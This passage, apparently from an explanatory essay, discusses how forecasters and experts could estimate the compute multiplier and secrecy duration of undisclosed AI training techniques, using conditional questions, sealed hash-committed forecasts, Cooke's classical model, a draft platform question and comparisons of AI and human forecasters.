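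A multiplier of 10 equals the largest that Amodei says companies occasionally find and the low end of Aschenbrenner's range, so Aschenbrenner's figure was not absurd for a single technique. But competitors learned this technique long before GPT-5 came out, so GPT-5's success shows how much a method can be worth but not how much OpenAI gained by hiding this one. Shlegeris could be right that the companies have few important secrets left in 2026, even though one of them had a secret technique with a tenfold multiplier in early 2024.

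Anthropic's lead in coding is some evidence that an advantage can last. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model that Anthropic had released months earlier. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic's models consistently beat OpenAI's at coding before GPT-5. OpenAI was not short of compute, so Anthropic probably had better data or post-training for code, and OpenAI took many months to catch up. Anthropic may have just cared more about coding, and Josh You's account of OpenAI's opinion is second-hand. But a lead in one skill can almost disappear in an index that averages many tests, so an expert who judges a company's secrets by its overall lag would miss it.

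## How could the question be asked so that the answer can be checked?

The value of an undisclosed technique depends on how good the model would have been without it, and no event settles that. Once OpenAI had trained o1 with its reasoning method, nobody could observe the model it would have built otherwise.

Experts in other fields have answered similar questions in a way that others could partly check. Ocean-going ships that entered the Great Lakes through the St. Lawrence Seaway brought invasive species with them. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study in which nine specialists estimated what fishing and other benefits of the lakes would have been worth if the seaway had never opened. The researchers put the loss at about $138 million a year. Nobody can check that figure, but the specialists also answered 13 questions whose answers government agencies published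 later. The researchers used the specialists' accuracy on those questions to decide whose estimates to trust.

According to Colson and Cooke, the ideal subject for expert judgment is something measurable in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. A technique's compute multiplier fits that description, because a developer could in theory train the model with and without the technique. The date when an open-weight model catches up fits less well, because it depends heavily on people's behaviour, such as a company's decision to release its weights, and predictive expertise may not exist for such outcomes.

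Insiders are best placed to estimate a multiplier, but confidentiality mostly keeps them quiet, and they have a stake in the answer. An employee with shares in her company, for example, gains if investors think its secrets are valuable. A scoring rule such as the Brier score makes honesty the best strategy only for someone who cares more about her score than about the effect of her answer.

### If the company published its recipe

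One way to get a checkable answer is to make the question conditional on publication. Forecasters could estimate the chance that an open-weight model will match a particular closed model within a year if the closed model's developer publishes the training recipe, and the chance if it doesn't. If they say 70 and 45 per cent, publication appears to be worth 25 percentage points. Researchers already ask conditional questions about AI, as when Tetlock and co-authors (2026) asked economists, AI company staff and others what would happen to the American economy if AI progress was "rapid".

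But the difference between two conditional forecasts isn't necessarily the effect of the condition. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. They might win because the economy is already bad, and then the answer is yes even if their policies do no harm. Similarly, a company might publish its recipe because competitors are about to work it out anyway. Open models would then be more likely to catch up after publication, even if nobody learned anything from the recipe.

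A question about the multiplier itself has a related problem, because the techniques a company publishes may not be typical of its secrets. Suppose half of a company's secret techniques have a multiplier of 3 and the other half 1.2, for an average of 2.1. The company publishes 10 per cent of the valuable ones and 60 per cent of the others. Only one in seven published techniques is then valuable, and their average multiplier is about 1.5. Forecasters who correctly predicted 1.5 would still have too low a figure for the secret techniques as a whole.

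The company could remove this bias by choosing at random which techniques to publish, or reduce it by publishing everything after a fixed period, such as two years. It would have little reason to agree to either. Forecasters can also make the conditions more specific, for example by stating how much compute the follower has and whether competitors have already announced similar results. This brings the conditional forecast closer to a causal one, but each extra condition makes the question less likely to resolve.

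### Sealed forecasts

Insiders could give their estimates now if nobody read them until the technique was public. An employee would write down what the technique is, her estimate of its multiplier and how long she expects it to stay secret. A trustee could keep the document, or the employee could use a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that is practically impossible to reverse. She would publish the code immediately and the text after the technique became public. Anyone could then run the text through the same function and confirm that she hadn't changed it.

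She should add a long random string to the text before computing the code. Otherwise, if the text contained only a few likely words and a number, a competitor could try every plausible version until one produced the same code.

If OpenAI's staff had sealed such forecasts when reports of Q* appeared, outsiders could have opened them 14 months later, when R1 came out. A forecast that the secret would last two to four years would have been too long. Outsiders could not have checked the staff's estimates of the multiplier until someone measured it.

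Sealing prevents people from changing their forecasts, but someone could still seal ten different estimates and reveal only the best. A trustee should therefore record how many forecasts each person makes and open all of those about a technique at the same time. Employees would still need their company's permission. Forecasts about techniques that never become public would stay sealed, so the results would cover only the secrets that came out, as the history of o1 and R1 does.

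### Scoring the experts with Cooke's method

The Great Lakes researchers used Roger Cooke's classical model. Each expert answers the questions of interest, along with seed questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert usually gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, which means she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the true value lies between the outer two.

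She gets two scores for her answers to the seed questions. The first, statistical accuracy, is the probability that someone whose stated probabilities were correct would do at least as badly by chance. If the truth falls outside three of her ten ranges, this probability is 0.07. It is about 0.01 for four misses and 0.002 for five. The second, information, is higher when her ranges are narrower. Her weight in the combined estimate is the product of the two scores, or zero if her statistical accuracy is below a cutoff.

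A documented lag can serve as a seed question. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Before the release, organisers could have asked how many days behind closed models Ergo would be on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. Raschka's answer was 175. Suppose two experts had given these estimates:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 60 days | 50 days |
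| Median | 100 days | 130 days |
| 95th percentile | 150 days | 300 days |
| True value (175 days) | Outside the range | Inside the range |
| Information score | 0.83 | 0.08 |

To calculate the information score, the organisers take the lowest and highest values anyone gave, 50 and 300, and extend that range by 10 per cent at each end. This gives a background range of 25 to 325 days. An expert's three values divide it into four parts, to which she has given probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent. The score is the sum over the four parts of

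probability × ln(probability ÷ part's share of the background range)

Expert A put 45 per cent of his probability between 60 and 100 days. That interval covers 13.3 per cent of the background range, so it adds 0.45 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.133), or 0.55, to his score. Expert B spread her probability more evenly and scored much lower.

One miss doesn't show that A is a bad judge, since even a perfectly accurate expert should miss one question in ten. Suppose each of them answers ten seed questions with similar information scores, and A misses four while B misses one. A's statistical accuracy is 0.013 and B's is 0.65. Their combined scores are then 0.01 and 0.05, so B gets five times as much weight despite her wide ranges. (This calculation is simplified. The full accuracy score also checks how often the truth falls above and below the median.)

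In the Great Lakes study, the specialist who gave the narrowest ranges overall had the worst accuracy score, less than two billionths, while the one who gave the widest had the best, 0.45. Only two of the nine specialists received any weight.

Such results are common. Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of 322 experts in 33 studies had accuracy scores above 0.05. Weighting the experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies, even on seed questions not used to set the weights. Reputation is a poor substitute for a test, because experts' rankings of each other follow experience and publications but not performance on the seed questions.

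The method depends on seed questions that test the right skill. Someone who follows model releases closely might predict lags well without knowing anything about the techniques behind the models. Experiments that an open developer has finished but not published would make better seeds. The developer could train small models with and without a new technique and withhold the multiplier until the experts had answered. These questions would test the same kind of judgment as the question about undisclosed techniques.

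Even good seed questions don't fully validate the final estimate. None of the 33 studies later obtained the true values of the quantities being estimated. The method is also "fairly demanding", as Hanea and Nane write in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. A panel would at least have to collect numerical ranges, unlike the RAND workshop, which collected yes-or-no answers.

### A draft question

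A forecasting platform could ask the following question at the start of 2027:

*If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google publishes a previously undisclosed training technique in 2027, what compute multiplier will the first independent test find?*

- The company must say that it used the technique to train a closed model it had released at least six months earlier. Nobody else may have already published the technique in enough detail for others to repeat it.
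- If several techniques qualify, the question is about the first one published.
- The test must come from a team that the company neither employs nor pays, within 12 months of publication. If several tests qualify, the first one counts.
- The team must train models of several sizes with and without the technique, changing nothing else. The largest training run with the technique must use at least 10²² FLOP.
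- The multiplier is the compute needed to match that run's score without the technique, divided by the compute the run used. If ten times the compute isn't enough, the answer is "10 or more".
- The score comes from a test with private questions, which the platform chooses before forecasting opens.
- Forecasters divide 100 per cent between five ranges: below 1.2, from 1.2 to just under 2, from 2 to just under 5, from 5 to just under 10, and 10 or more.
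- The platform annuls the question if no technique or no test qualifies.

Most of these rules exist to prevent disputes like the ones on Manifold over what counted as "GPT-4" or "open". Insiders could submit sealed forecasts on the same question, and the platform could compare them with the public ones.

The question still has serious weaknesses. Companies choose what to publish, so the question probably measures their less valuable secrets. It is also quite likely to be annulled, leaving forecasters with no score, as happened with Metaculus' question about frontier open-source models in 2026.

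The largest known training run used about 50,000 times as much compute as the required run. A technique's multiplier can change a lot over such an increase, as the Transformer's did over a much smaller one. Raising the minimum compute would make the result more relevant, but fewer teams could afford the run. The platform would also need fairly easy test questions, since models this small would get almost every hard one wrong with or without the technique.

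The outside team may also implement the technique badly and underestimate the multiplier. Techniques can depend on each other, so one that does little in the team's model might do much more in the company's. Finally, a multiplier doesn't show how long the technique stayed exclusive, so the platform would need a second question about when a competitor first used it.

### The LEAP question about "rapid" progress

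Some organisers avoid the need for an objective answer by asking experts what other experts will say. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its LEAP panel and then misreported the result.

The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that "rapid" best matched what had happened, and their average answer was 23 per cent. But the institute's report said that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, and a footnote said that the question asked for the probability that the panel would choose "rapid".

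The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why these are different quantities. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. She also thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with a probability of 90 per cent if progress really was rapid, and 20 per cent if it wasn't. The chance that it chooses "rapid" is then

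0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

Suppose instead that 90 and 20 per cent are the shares of panelists who would choose "rapid" in each case. The average share she expects is also 36 per cent, which is her best answer because the institute scores by squared error. If it scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 20 per cent, even though her belief about AI would still be 23 per cent.

Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, first noticed the problem. After discussions with titotal, the institute changed the report and now says that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panelists will choose "rapid". The change doesn't fix the data, because nobody knows which question the panelists thought they were answering. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

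The institute defended the format by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. It also argued that the error had little effect on its main findings, and titotal agrees that one question out of 18 doesn't invalidate the others. He recommends asking experts three separate questions: what they believe, which answer the panel is most likely to choose, and what share of the panel would agree with them if they turned out to be right.

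The same approach would work for undisclosed techniques. An expert could give her own estimate of a technique's multiplier and then predict the median estimate of a panel that meets after publication. Organisers want to know the first answer but can score only the second. Asking insiders to predict their colleagues' answers could also make them more candid. A commenter on titotal's post points out that researchers often ask about other people to reduce the pressure to give a respectable answer. An employee who won't say that her company's secrets are worth little might be willing to say that half her team thinks so.

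### What AI forecasters could add

AI systems could answer many more of these questions than human experts have time for, and on ordinary forecasting questions they are now close to the best humans. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in Metaculus' test, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The 95 per cent interval for the spring result runs from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

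The choice of bots matters, though. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals in summer, and humans took the top four places on the individual leaderboard. In September 2026, an AI won another competition, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a similar claim about the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes it. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the human scores date from 2024 and that the AI systems answered different questions. Its *Not So Fast* adds that the systems may be copying market prices. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the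 dispute, but copying would be a real problem here because there are no market prices for secret techniques that the systems could copy.

Accuracy on ordinary questions may not carry over to this subject. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that language models' forecasting ability varies greatly with what the question is about and how it is worded. Giving the models news articles helped in some fields and hurt in others. The models sometimes gave rumours too much weight or let the meaning of a term drift. Both mistakes would be easy to make when judging secret techniques, since much of the public evidence is rumour and people use words like "frontier" loosely.

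Conditional questions are less well tested. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind the best superforecasters.

The institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game similar to Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to observe the effect that the AI was trying to predict. Small training runs with and without a technique would similarly test forecasts of what that technique is worth.

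A company could also run an experiment with bots that wouldn't work with people, who can't forget a secret once they know it. It could give one copy of a bot the public evidence and another copy the same evidence plus a description of the technique. Each copy would forecast how well the company's next model will do, and the company could publish both forecasts without revealing the technique. The difference between them would show how much the secret changes a well-informed forecaster's expectations, which is close to what Shlegeris tried to estimate for himself. It wouldn't show how much the technique improves the model, because a bot might not recognize why the technique matters. AI forecasters, like human ones, have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress.
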